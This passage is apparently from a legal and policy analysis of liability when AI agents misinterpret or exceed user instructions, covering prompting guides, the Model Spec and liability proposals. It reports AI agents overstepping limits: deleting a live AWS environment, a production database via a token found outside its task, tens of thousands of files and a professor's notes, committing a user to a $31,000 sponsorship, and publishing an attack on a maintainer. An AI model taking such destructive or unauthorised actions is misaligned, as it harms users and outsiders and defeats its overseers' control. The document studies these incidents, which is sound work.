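| Fable 5.1 | Sometimes adds unrequested fixes, and sometimes asks permission for work already requested | List what to leave out, and say when to proceed without asking |

Some of Anthropic's advice has stayed the same. In 2025 it was already telling customers who moved to Claude 4 to be specific about the behaviour they wanted. But a customer who had learned to restrain Opus 4.6 would soon have had to ask Opus 4.7 for more. OpenAI's advice also depends on the model. By July 2026 it had separate prompting guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026).

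The companies disagree on what counts as overstepping. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists defensive backups among the unrequested actions that customers may want to rule out, while OpenAI's 2025 rules recommend making a backup before any irreversible step.

### Why a developer might choose a literal model

Anthropic says literalness brings precision and suits customers who have tuned their prompts carefully or need predictable behaviour from a chain of automated steps. If a model carries out 20 steps in a row and reads one step in 100 differently from how the programmer expected, about 18% of runs will contain at least one such surprise, assuming the surprises are independent. When a literal model gets a step wrong, the programmer can usually fix the problem by correcting the instruction once, whereas a model that guesses may go wrong at a different step the next day.

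A literal model should also overreach less, because it does not add tasks to the ones it was given. But this depends on the user's instructions being narrow. "Clean up" is broad enough to cover deleting everything, so a model that takes it literally can do far more than the user wanted.

Most of the harm from literal reading falls on people who write loosely, and they may include professionals. Anthropic describes companies that use Claude to review code and have told it to "be conservative" or "only report high-severity issues". Opus 4.8 is better than earlier models at finding bugs, but these companies may see it report fewer. It may investigate just as thoroughly, find a bug, and then leave it out as too minor. Anthropic recommends asking for every issue, however uncertain, and filtering the list afterwards.

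If one of the omitted bugs later brings down an online shop, the developer can say that the company asked for a short list. The company can reply that the same words had worked for months and that only the model changed. That reply is stronger for users of a chat app, who may not get to test their prompts before the model changes, than for a software company, which normally can. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models.

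Customers can lower a model's "effort" setting to make it work faster and use less computing, and Opus 4.8 is most literal at the lower settings. An employer that chooses a low setting to save money may therefore be giving its staff an agent that is worse at interpreting their instructions.

### Can a warning move responsibility back to the user?

Anthropic's guide is written for companies that build products on Claude, which can study it, test the model and add the recommended instructions. Anthropic warns that, without guidance, Opus 4.6 may take actions that are hard to reverse, and supplies a paragraph telling it to ask first. A company that leaves this paragraph out has little excuse if an employee loses a folder as a result.

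The warning also counts against Anthropic, because it shows that the company knew about the danger and had a remedy a few sentences long. The tyre maker in *Uniroyal* also had a safer design available, and its warning label did not protect it from liability. Anthropic could turn the precaution on by default, which would cover people who never read documentation. Customers who run agents on disposable test machines, where constant questions would be a nuisance, could switch it off.

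Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* provides a similar argument about overreach. It includes a sample instruction telling the model to report anything outside the task instead of fixing or extending it. Anthropic found that the instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions without measurably changing how often the model succeeded. This is close to what a claimant needs to show about a safer alternative design, although the overreach here mostly produced extra code and test files rather than lost documents.

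Under another sample instruction in the same guide, Claude would treat ambiguity as "a careful colleague" would, making routine decisions itself and checking only when different readings would lead to materially different work. This resembles the rule that a question should be worth the trouble of answering. But Anthropic offers the instruction for customers to use, so users benefit only if the deployer has added it.

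A deployer can also give the model an instruction that doesn't fit its app. To stop Fable 5.1 from pausing needlessly, Anthropic suggests telling it that the user is not watching and cannot answer questions. The model can still stop before destructive actions, but Anthropic warns that the instruction can make it ask less about ambiguous requests. If a deployer uses this instruction in an app where users can answer questions, the model is given false information and may not ask them when it should.

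The wedding photographer probably won't see any of these warnings, because Anthropic publishes them in technical documentation for software developers. A warning is supposed to let someone take a precaution, which the photographer can't do without knowing about it. Displaying the warning beside the app's text box might help, but "this model takes instructions literally" would still leave the photographer to work out which words could cause problems.

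Even a photographer who had read the advice might not have expected the files to be erased. Anthropic's "golden rule" for customers is to show an instruction to a colleague who knows little about the task, because an instruction that would confuse the colleague will also confuse Claude. A colleague asked to clean up a desktop might ask which files to keep, but would be unlikely to erase them all. The user could reasonably expect an unnecessary question at worst.

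People also find it hard to be specific when they don't know what they have left out. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* acknowledges that someone doing unfamiliar work "may not know what questions to ask", and suggests first asking Claude to look for their blind spots. This takes little effort and is probably useful. It also supports the view that the system is sometimes better placed than the user to notice what is missing.

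### Terms of service

Developers and deployers can try to use a contract term to make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. JPMorgan's decision to leave its agent's losses with the customer has this effect. Unlike a warning, such a term can bind people who accepted it without reading it. The licence in *Mortenson* protected the software company.

A contract term that makes users responsible for actions an agent takes "on your behalf" assigns them the loss, but it is not evidence that they were careless. Its scope is also open to dispute. The phrase most naturally covers actions within the task, and an agent that empties a second folder has arguably gone outside it. Europe's new product directive would also stop a manufacturer from relying on such a term against an injured consumer.

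### Could a published rulebook become the standard?

OpenAI invites people to judge its models by the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that the Spec should be useful for diagnosing incidents. A user whose agent deleted six months of email without asking could therefore point to an example where OpenAI classed this as a violation.

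A court might treat the Spec as evidence of what ordinary consumers expect, although few have read it. More plausibly, it could treat the compliant reply in the example as evidence that a safer design was available, because the developer had described one and considered it practical enough to aim for. Even then, not every departure from the Spec would be a defect, since many of its rules concern matters such as tone.

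OpenAI would reply that the Spec is a target and that it has always said its models fall short. It usually writes the rules to describe how its models should behave within about three months. This is a fair answer when a rule is new. But the rules on scope and side effects date from September 2025, and by December 2026 a developer could no longer say that its models were about to learn the basic requirements of those rules. OpenAI also says it treats accidentally training a model to act against the Spec as "a serious bug".

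*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and the company has published the results by section. Because the tests use only a few examples for each rule, a good score wouldn't prove that a particular agent was safe. A poor score on side effects would matter more, because it would show that the developer knew about the weakness when it released the product.

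The Spec is less helpful in difficult cases. Its rules rely on judgements about what is reasonable or proportionate, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on hard cases. A court would still have to decide whether "tidy" included deleting a backup. The Spec also covers only the model, so if a deployer had removed the approval step or given the agent access to a shared drive, it would explain only part of what went wrong.

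OpenAI published at least five versions of its rules between September 2025 and October 2026, and it tells each model to follow the version it was trained on. Someone who lost files in November 2026 might therefore find a rule on the website that OpenAI wrote after it had finished training the model. It would be fairest to judge a product by the version in force when the developer released or last updated it, plus any later rule the developer could easily have applied through an update.

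Holding developers to their published rules could also discourage them from publishing any. A company that said only "our models try to be helpful" would give claimants little to quote. Courts could reduce the advantage of being vague by using one developer's rules as evidence of what its competitors could have done. If OpenAI's models can offer to archive emails before deleting them, a rival with similar technology would have to explain why its agent could not.

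## Who has been blamed when an AI agent did the wrong thing?

The user has usually been blamed, but seldom for how they worded the request. In four widely reported incidents between December 2025 and November 2026, an AI agent deleted something that people needed. At most one of the four was a case of literal compliance. People argued afterwards mostly about permissions, backups and missing safeguards.

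### The AWS outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025 a service run by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro concluded that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the service ran in.

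In a rebuttal published the same week, Amazon blamed the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said somebody had set up a role (a bundle of permissions) wrongly, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also stressed that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer got in touch about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company as saying that AI's involvement was a "coincidence" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

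These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent did with its permissions, and Amazon explains why it had them. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, offers no other sequence of events, and doesn't say how long the "brief" interruption lasted. By Porter and colleagues' test for causation, the loose permissions and the choice to delete both caused the outage, because the service would probably have stayed up if either had been absent.

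A second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer, is still in dispute. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company acknowledges the incident but disputes where it happened.

Amazon's point about "any developer tool" is right about the permissions but much weaker about the deletion. A badly configured role lets its holder delete a live environment, but a conventional tool does so only when a person tells it to. If a human engineer with the same role had deleted the environment to fix a fault, Amazon would surely have asked why the engineer thought that was a good idea, as well as who set up the role.

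It is hard to judge the engineer, partly because neither account gives the instruction. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". If the request was as broad as "fix this", the agent may have complied literally, since rebuilding from scratch fixes many faults and is routine in test systems. If it was narrower, the deletion was overreach. I find overreach more likely than Amazon's press office does, but nobody outside the company can be sure without the wording.

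We also don't know whether Kiro asked before the deletion. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports AWS's statement that users configure what Kiro can do and that by default it requests authorization before acting. If that is right, someone either switched the requests off or approved the deletion, which is the best support for calling the incident user error. But the Financial Times also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require. Both look like decisions AWS made as the deployer.

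After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this casts doubt on the claim of simple user error. That is only partly fair, because a company may add a safeguard even when an employee's carelessness was to blame. American courts generally refuse to treat later safeguards as proof of negligence or a defect, since companies might otherwise hesitate to add them. Courts can accept such safeguards as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. AWS would struggle to dispute it, because it had already required a second approval for comparable work.

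Both Amazon and the newspaper's sources had reasons to favor their own accounts. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription. The sources were anonymous Amazon employees, and some may have resented the company's push to use the tool. According to Engadget, Amazon wanted 80% of staff to use it every week and tracked whether they did. Amazon was also the developer, the deployer and the user's employer, so calling the incident "user error" kept responsibility within the company. Customers who could not see their bills could complain to Amazon whether the user or the tool was at fault.

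A month later Amazon described another problem a little differently. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document about a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor until someone removed the reference before a meeting. The edit may have been a cover-up or a correction. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact than it should have". Amazon thereby at least admits that a well-built system limits what one mistake can do, which is also the fairest reading of the December outage. The access controls failed, as Amazon says, but an agent chose the deletion, as the Financial Times says, so blaming a user is the least convincing part of Amazon's explanation.

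### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when some login details failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used a single command, which took nine seconds and also deleted the backups because Railway kept them in the same volume.

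Nobody had meant to let the agent delete volumes. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answers that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. He also says that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the route the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway therefore already had a safer design elsewhere in its product, which is much of what a claimant in a design defect case has to show.

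Crane blamed Railway and Cursor, whose advertised guardrails had not worked. He put off the question of the model's responsibility and called a lawyer. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a statement quoted by Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, he blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, though he added that Railway had since fixed the route it used. By calling it a "customer" AI, Cooper placed the agent on PocketOS's side of the dispute. Under Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, one reader asked why anyone would let an agent run the delete command, though Crane said he didn't know he had allowed it.

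The agent overreached, and its written explanation, which Crane published, includes the line "you never asked me to delete anything". The agent also made an execution error by assuming that the deletion would affect only the test system. Even if it had been right about that, it would still have gone beyond its task. A more literal agent would have reported the mismatched login and stopped.

Railway confirms the command, the token and the deletion, but the only evidence for the task and the agent's reasons is Crane's account and the agent's output. Futurism sensibly warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. A language model asked to explain its conduct generates a plausible explanation from the text it is given, and an angry question tends to produce a contrite answer. Crane calls the result a confession, but an agent cannot admit liability on behalf of Cursor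 or Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the story.

Railway restored the data a few days later, but rental firms had already spent a Saturday with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Those firms had not chosen the agent, the token or the host, so they cannot be blamed for user error.

### The 48,000 files

The next case rests on a single Reddit post that has since been deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The fullest account, InternetUA's Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), says the developer was building software to analyse old stock-option data and had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

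Ten of the eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent was rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions and deleted about 55,500 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. It began its message to the developer by telling him to stop and read because it had broken something.

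If the post is accurate, this was purely an execution error. The user had said explicitly what not to touch, and the agent seems to have been trying to obey. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, attributes the loss to a clean-up script that the agent wrote, which failed to recognise the links. The agent evidently had permission to run that script on the real machine, so only the instruction to spare the originals protected them.

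Reddit commenters blamed the developer anyway. A bot that summarises discussions on the site reported that they had harshly criticised him for neglecting basic practices, chiefly for not keeping a copy of his work on a remote server. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, sums up their view with slang for people whose own recklessness catches up with them.

The developer's failure to keep a remote copy made the loss larger but did not cause the deletion. A court could still count it against him, as with the unworn seat belt in *Daly*. He had a version history on his own computer, but the script destroyed its stored files too. PocketOS had made the same mistake of keeping its backups where the deletion could reach them, although its host had designed the backups that way.

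Some users accept this kind of blame without prompting. Nolan describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer whose setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat a website's real system as a duplicate and delete its live database. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent". He was more at fault than the developer with the junctions, because he had given the agent false information about what was safe to delete.

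### William Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law and his whole current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, whose details come from Baude, reports that he told the story as a public service announcement about using AI for mundane tasks and recovered the files through Dropbox.

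The agent must have had permission to change and delete files, which renumbering may well require. But no reading of "renumber" includes removing the notes, so this was not literal compliance. It was probably an execution error. For example, the agent may have made renumbered copies and deleted the originals without checking that the copies were complete. If it deleted the notes for some purpose of its own, it overreached. In its apology, the agent blamed "my own carelessness", which fits an execution error but is no better as evidence than the explanation Crane received.

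Of these users, Baude most resembles the owner of the emptied desktop. Both are professionals outside the software business who had a small chore and a folder of irreplaceable work. Baude would be hard to blame, because his request was clear, the task was trivial, and he had a backup. But the backup also leaves him little to sue for. He would get nothing under Europe's new directive, since he could recover the files and used them for work.

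### Why so few cases are literal compliance

In the cases of PocketOS, the 48,000 files and Baude's notes, the agent deleted data that no reading of its instructions covered. Only the AWS outage might have been literal compliance, and only if the unpublished instruction was very broad.

These four incidents are a poor sample because the press chose them. The press covers an agent that wipes a database in nine seconds, but not one that writes a well-sourced report on the wrong drug, a mistake the user may never notice. Literal compliance is likely to be more common among these less noticeable failures. In the experiments on unclear instructions, systems often complied literally, or at least guessed.

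In at least three of the four incidents, the traditional argument against the user, that they should have said what they meant, was unavailable. People who wanted to blame the user argued instead that the user should not have let the agent near those files, or should have kept a copy elsewhere. A user can't answer this complaint by writing better instructions. It often applies to deployers and hosts too, because they decide what a token can do and whether a deletion is reversible.

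Building rules around literal compliance alone would therefore be a mistake. A developer could make its agent much better at inferring what "clean up" means and still ship one that follows junctions into live files. A rule that excused users only when their wording was clear would have protected Baude and the developer on Reddit, but not the rental firms, which had given no instruction at all.

### How people divide blame in experiments

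Because the most vocal people dominate arguments on social media, experiments give a better idea of how people with no stake in the answer divide responsibility.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (2023), Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy asked 940 people to judge stories about a driver with a warning system. Some drivers had an AI assistant that either spoke or vibrated the steering wheel, and others had an instrument without AI. The driver avoided an accident in some stories but not in others. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were just tools, yet held them partly responsible for what happened. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference. Participants did not divide responsibility in this way between the driver and the instrument without AI.

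This result doesn't fit theories in which responsibility simply follows ability or control, because the assistant only gave a warning and the driver did all the driving. Calling the system AI seems to have been enough for people to assign it a share of the responsibility. A jury that thinks this way might be more willing to find fault with an AI product than with a simple one that behaves identically, particularly in states where the legal test is what ordinary consumers expect.

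The participants also gave the assistant more credit for avoided accidents than blame for the ones that happened. The researchers suggest that people relax their standards when nobody gets hurt. This pattern favors the developer, since the driver still gets most of the blame when an accident happens.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. They found that when only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

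This may explain why the phrase "user error" is so useful. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more when the user had done nothing obviously wrong. But in the AWS, PocketOS and Reddit cases, critics could point to a human mistake, such as a loose permission or a missing backup. If the pattern from the car study holds for software, finding any human mistake reduces the blame on the machine, even when the machine's mistake was worse. Neither car study tested that, and people may judge deleted files differently from road deaths.

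### Following the words to defeat the purpose

People comply literally with each other's requests, often deliberately. A parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child puts it down on the table and keeps playing. Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues call this a loophole, and have studied how people use and judge loopholes.

*Loopholes* (2025) found that exploiting loopholes is widespread, and that people mostly try it on equals and on those with power over them. Participants expected others to look for a loophole when their goals conflicted with those of the person making the request and refusing openly would have bad consequences for them. Participants also reliably told loopholes apart from both compliance and refusal.

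People judge using a loophole more leniently than openly refusing. They expect it to cause less trouble and upset, and they can find it funny. A companion study, *Learning loopholes* (2025), found that children start using loopholes at around five or six, and that they too expect to get into less trouble for it than for disobeying. But the child with the tablet is still in some trouble, so "but you said" is at best a partial excuse.

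A child's excuse of having taken a parent literally can work because the parent can't be certain that the child understood, and the words did leave room for another reading. Both reasons weaken for a system that demonstrably understands. Anyone who exploits a loophole must first work out what the speaker wanted, in order to avoid doing it. The excuse therefore depends on the possibility of an honest misunderstanding, which is ruled out by evidence that the model knew what the user meant.

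Unlike the child, most AI agents have no competing goal. An agent that empties a desktop, for example, gains nothing by it. The models that read "some" as "one" are the exception, and their behaviour looks very much like exploiting a loophole. The other agents are probably more like a new employee who misunderstood.

Refusing to put down a tablet is defiance, while getting round the order is at least a little clever. With an AI agent, however, literal compliance can do more harm than refusal. Refusing to touch the desktop wastes a minute, but following the instruction literally can destroy a thesis. If people are as lenient about loopholes with machines as they are with each other, they will be too easy on the more damaging failure. The studies don't show whether they are. They also don't measure how much blame the speaker deserves for leaving the loophole open, which is what a developer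 would most want a jury to consider.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

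One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The panel misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, yet they received much of the blame. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, suddenly had to take over with confusing readings. They made errors that automation had helped cause.

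The idea concerns a mismatch between how much control someone had and how much blame they receive, including when that person isn't blameless. It is harder to apply than people sometimes assume because it requires evidence about both control and blame.

For the AWS outage, the evidence about blame fits well. Amazon publicly and explicitly blamed a user and cleared the product, which it was selling to other companies at the time. The evidence about control is mixed. Kiro asked for authorization by default, so the engineer may have had a simple way to stop the deletion, which the Air France pilots did not have. But the company had pushed staff to use the tool, let it inherit their permissions and not required a second approval. If the engineer knew that the agent could act, but not that its inherited permissions were broad enough to take down a live service, they had much less control than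 "user error" implies.

Amazon named nobody and announced no discipline. The "user" in its statement could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever configured the role. Its remedy was peer review, a change to the system in line with Elish's analysis. The outage therefore fits the idea of a crumple zone in how Amazon publicly explained it, but perhaps not in its consequences for anyone. The description would fit completely if the engineer turned out to have lost a bonus or a job over it.

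The developer on Reddit is a better match in one way, since commenters blamed him for damage done by a script he didn't write. PocketOS is a worse match, because Crane had 6.8 million views and a host, Railway, that needed its customers' trust, and most of the changes afterwards were to Railway's product. Users may be more likely to avoid becoming the crumple zone if they can complain to a large audience.

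Railway's phrase "rogue customer AI" suggests that the agent can take the blame just as the nearest human can. The phrase makes the AI sound like an outsider nobody could have controlled, and blaming it spares the companies that issued an all-powerful token, built the agent and trained the model. Because the agent can't lose its job or pay damages, it is even more convenient to blame than the nearest human. California bars defendants from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously, but companies can still say so in press statements.

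## What rules have been proposed for dividing responsibility?

The main proposals start from the fact that an AI agent cannot pay for the harm it does, so a person or company has to. They disagree about who that should be, and about whether the injured person must first prove that somebody was careless. In the most detailed proposal, by Yiheng Yao, a user who set only the goal generally isn't responsible for the means the agent chose. None of the proposals deals mainly with literal compliance, and several are hard to apply to it.

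Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that by October the US government was relying on the threat of lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI companies careful, but that it was unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would have to pay. According to the law professor Gabriel Weil, current law might hold nobody liable if an agent did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found only one official framework written specifically for AI agents, released by Singapore in January 2026.

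### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. When two people share a plan, their parts fit together, each adjusts to what the other does, and both know what they are trying to achieve. Yao doesn't think that current AI systems can share a plan, because they have no commitments, but users often treat them as if they could. A court can therefore ask where the apparent plan broke down and apply the rules it already has for people who work together.

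In pure tool use, the user controls each step, and ordinary product law applies.

In joint planning, one side decides what to do and the other works out how. Usually the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, but sometimes the AI gives advice and a person carries it out. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao compares the lawyers to professionals who rely on a consultant and have a duty to question the advice. If ChatGPT had presented the invented cases as real ones it had looked up, with no sign of doubt, its developer might be liable too.

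In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao applies an old rule about employees to these cases. An employer pays for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even on a minor detour, but not when they abandon the job for business of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao treats a drifting agent as being on a frolic, so the user is no longer responsible. The developer is then strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for building a system that could leave its assigned task without checking with anyone.

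One incident can include more than one kind of interaction. In February 2026 a software maintainer rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent, which then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, but did not review the post. Yao treats the original delegation as joint planning and the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift. Publishing the attack without asking anyone raises a question about the system's design.

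### The independent-contractor test

A user who sets a goal and leaves the rest to an agent resembles someone who hires an independent contractor. American law makes employers pay for the wrongs of workers whose methods they control, but generally not clients who specify only the result. If a homeowner hires a firm to paint the house and a painter drops a ladder on a neighbour's car, the neighbour normally has to claim from the firm. Yao would treat a user who says "arrange a speaking slot" like the homeowner, because the user doesn't choose whom the agent contacts or what it offers them.

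The comparison is incomplete because the neighbour can sue the painting firm, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao holds the developer or deployer liable instead, as the party that gave a contractor dangerous tools and no limits on using them. That is a big step, since a ladder manufacturer doesn't pay every time a painter drops a ladder. If anything justifies it, it is that the developer also shaped the agent's judgement.

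The test also determines only who compensates outsiders. If the agent empties the user's own desktop, the user is the one seeking compensation. To get it, the user must show that the agent chose the means and also that the product was defective or that somebody was careless.

### Four questions for the log

Yao's main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of what the user typed, what the agent wrote, which tools it used and how the system changed. A court would ask four questions about the step that did the harm:

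1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally significant, harmful to outsiders or outside the user's ordinary environment?

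If the agent took an unauthorised step as a means to the user's goal, the case is joint planning and the contractor test applies. If the step was not a means to that goal, or the agent adopted a new aim that the user never saw, the case is drift. High risk creates a duty for the agent to ask first, but it does not decide the category.

### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao takes these facts from a *New York Times* report of March 2026.

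Heyneman clearly set a goal. Sponsorship could plausibly get him onto a conference programme, so the agent's promise to pay was connected to that goal, and Yao classes the case as joint planning even though the agent lacked authority. Yao doesn't settle what permissions Heyneman had granted. The agent could evidently send messages and negotiate, but a court would need the log and the settings to know whether he had let it commit his money. The high-risk boundary is the easiest part to apply, because promising $31,000 has legal consequences and the agent did not ask first.

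On this analysis, the developer, the deployer or whoever supplied the agent's tools may be liable for letting it agree to payments with no spending cap or confirmation. Heyneman's share of the responsibility would grow if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts. That seems a fair division between him and the developer, though his provable loss may be small because he never paid for the sponsorship and did get to attend.

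The organisers might still have had a claim against him. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that someone whose AI agent makes a contract cannot object that they didn't know what it was doing. It cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. Heyneman would do better to object that he had never authorised a purchase. If he lost, he would owe the full price and have to try to recover it from the developer.

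### When the agent did exactly what the user said

Suppose a user says "clean up my desktop" and an agent permanently deletes every file on it. The user set a goal, the agent had permission to delete files, and deletion is an ordinary way to clear a desktop. But the agent did something irreversible without asking, so Yao's test suggests that the developer is responsible.

The user wins here only because the deletion was irreversible, regardless of what "clean up" meant. The research agent, by contrast, received a question without its mention of surgery and wrote a well-sourced report largely about the wrong kind of bleeding. Under Yao's test it had no duty to ask, because it destroyed nothing and dealt with no outsiders, and its log would look in order.

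A court using Yao's method looks for the point at which the agent departed from what the user authorised. In a case of literal compliance, that is what the two sides dispute. The log records the user's words but may not show what the user meant, so the court must first decide how a reasonable assistant would have understood them. Yao concedes that a vague request can support either side, and would ask whether the user had a chance to see and accept the means. This test works for a sponsorship deal but is less practical for the hundreds of small choices in a research report.

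The user might instead have said "permanently delete everything on my desktop", forgetting about the thesis. This user chose the means as well as the goal, so the contractor test doesn't protect them. Yao still wants an agent to describe any irreversible act and get confirmation, but doesn't say whether the description must mention the thesis.

The categories could also reward the wrong behaviour, since a developer might find an absurdly literal agent easier to defend than one that strayed from its instructions. Literal compliance keeps a visible connection between the user's words and the harmful step, so a court would rarely call it drift, the category in which the developer is strictly liable.

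### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, with four requirements. An agent must get confirmation before any high-risk action, which could include previews and spending caps. When someone may rely on its advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain the advice is. During long tasks, it must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, for example by renewing its permissions or having a separate program review its work. The developer or deployer must keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

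Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have controls like these for technical risks. Yao is concerned with whether those controls also stop an agent before it spends a lot of money, harms an outsider or publishes a factual claim about someone.

A judge can check whether a product has these features without assessing the model's reasoning, which is an advantage. But a product can have a confirmation step that doesn't work. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when a prompt showed them one. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmations and that the standard needs testing.

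An agent can also meet all four requirements and still take people too literally. The periodic check comes closest to addressing this, but it compares the agent's progress with the goals the user *expressed*, so an agent that has taken "clean up" to mean "delete" will conclude that it is making good progress.

Users could waive some of this protection. If a user switches on an autonomous mode after a specific warning that matches the risk, a court could increase the user's share of the fault. But Yao would not let one setting waive all protection. Permission to "send replies autonomously", for example, would not cover inventing and sending defamatory claims about somebody.

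### Reasonable care without intentions

Ayres and Balkin start from a different problem, that people might escape liability by using an AI program where they would once have used a person. Liability often depends on intent, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that it hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. A company that used AI for work requiring special loyalty to a client would owe the highest standard of care, as it would with human staff.

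This approach suits literal compliance well. Nobody has to establish whether the agent "understood" the user, because losing files is a foreseeable result of deleting them. The developer must take reasonable care over training, testing and safeguards, and a warning doesn't excuse a careless design.

Ayres and Balkin argue that users have duties too. Their main example is defamation, where someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes and it makes some up. They expect users to take reasonable care in writing their prompts and in deciding whether to publish the answer. But they add that some future models may make things up so rarely that users can reasonably rely on them. By the same logic, users should need to spell out less as models get better at recognising unclear instructions.

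Developers may reply that nobody could have foreseen a particular misreading. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing liability rules. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that a developer should not escape liability for an injury just because the exact way it happened was new or obscure. That seems right for misread instructions, since developers know that agents misread people. Yao accepts that such general foreseeability can create a duty, but points out that it doesn't determine how to divide fault between a developer and a user who were both negligent.

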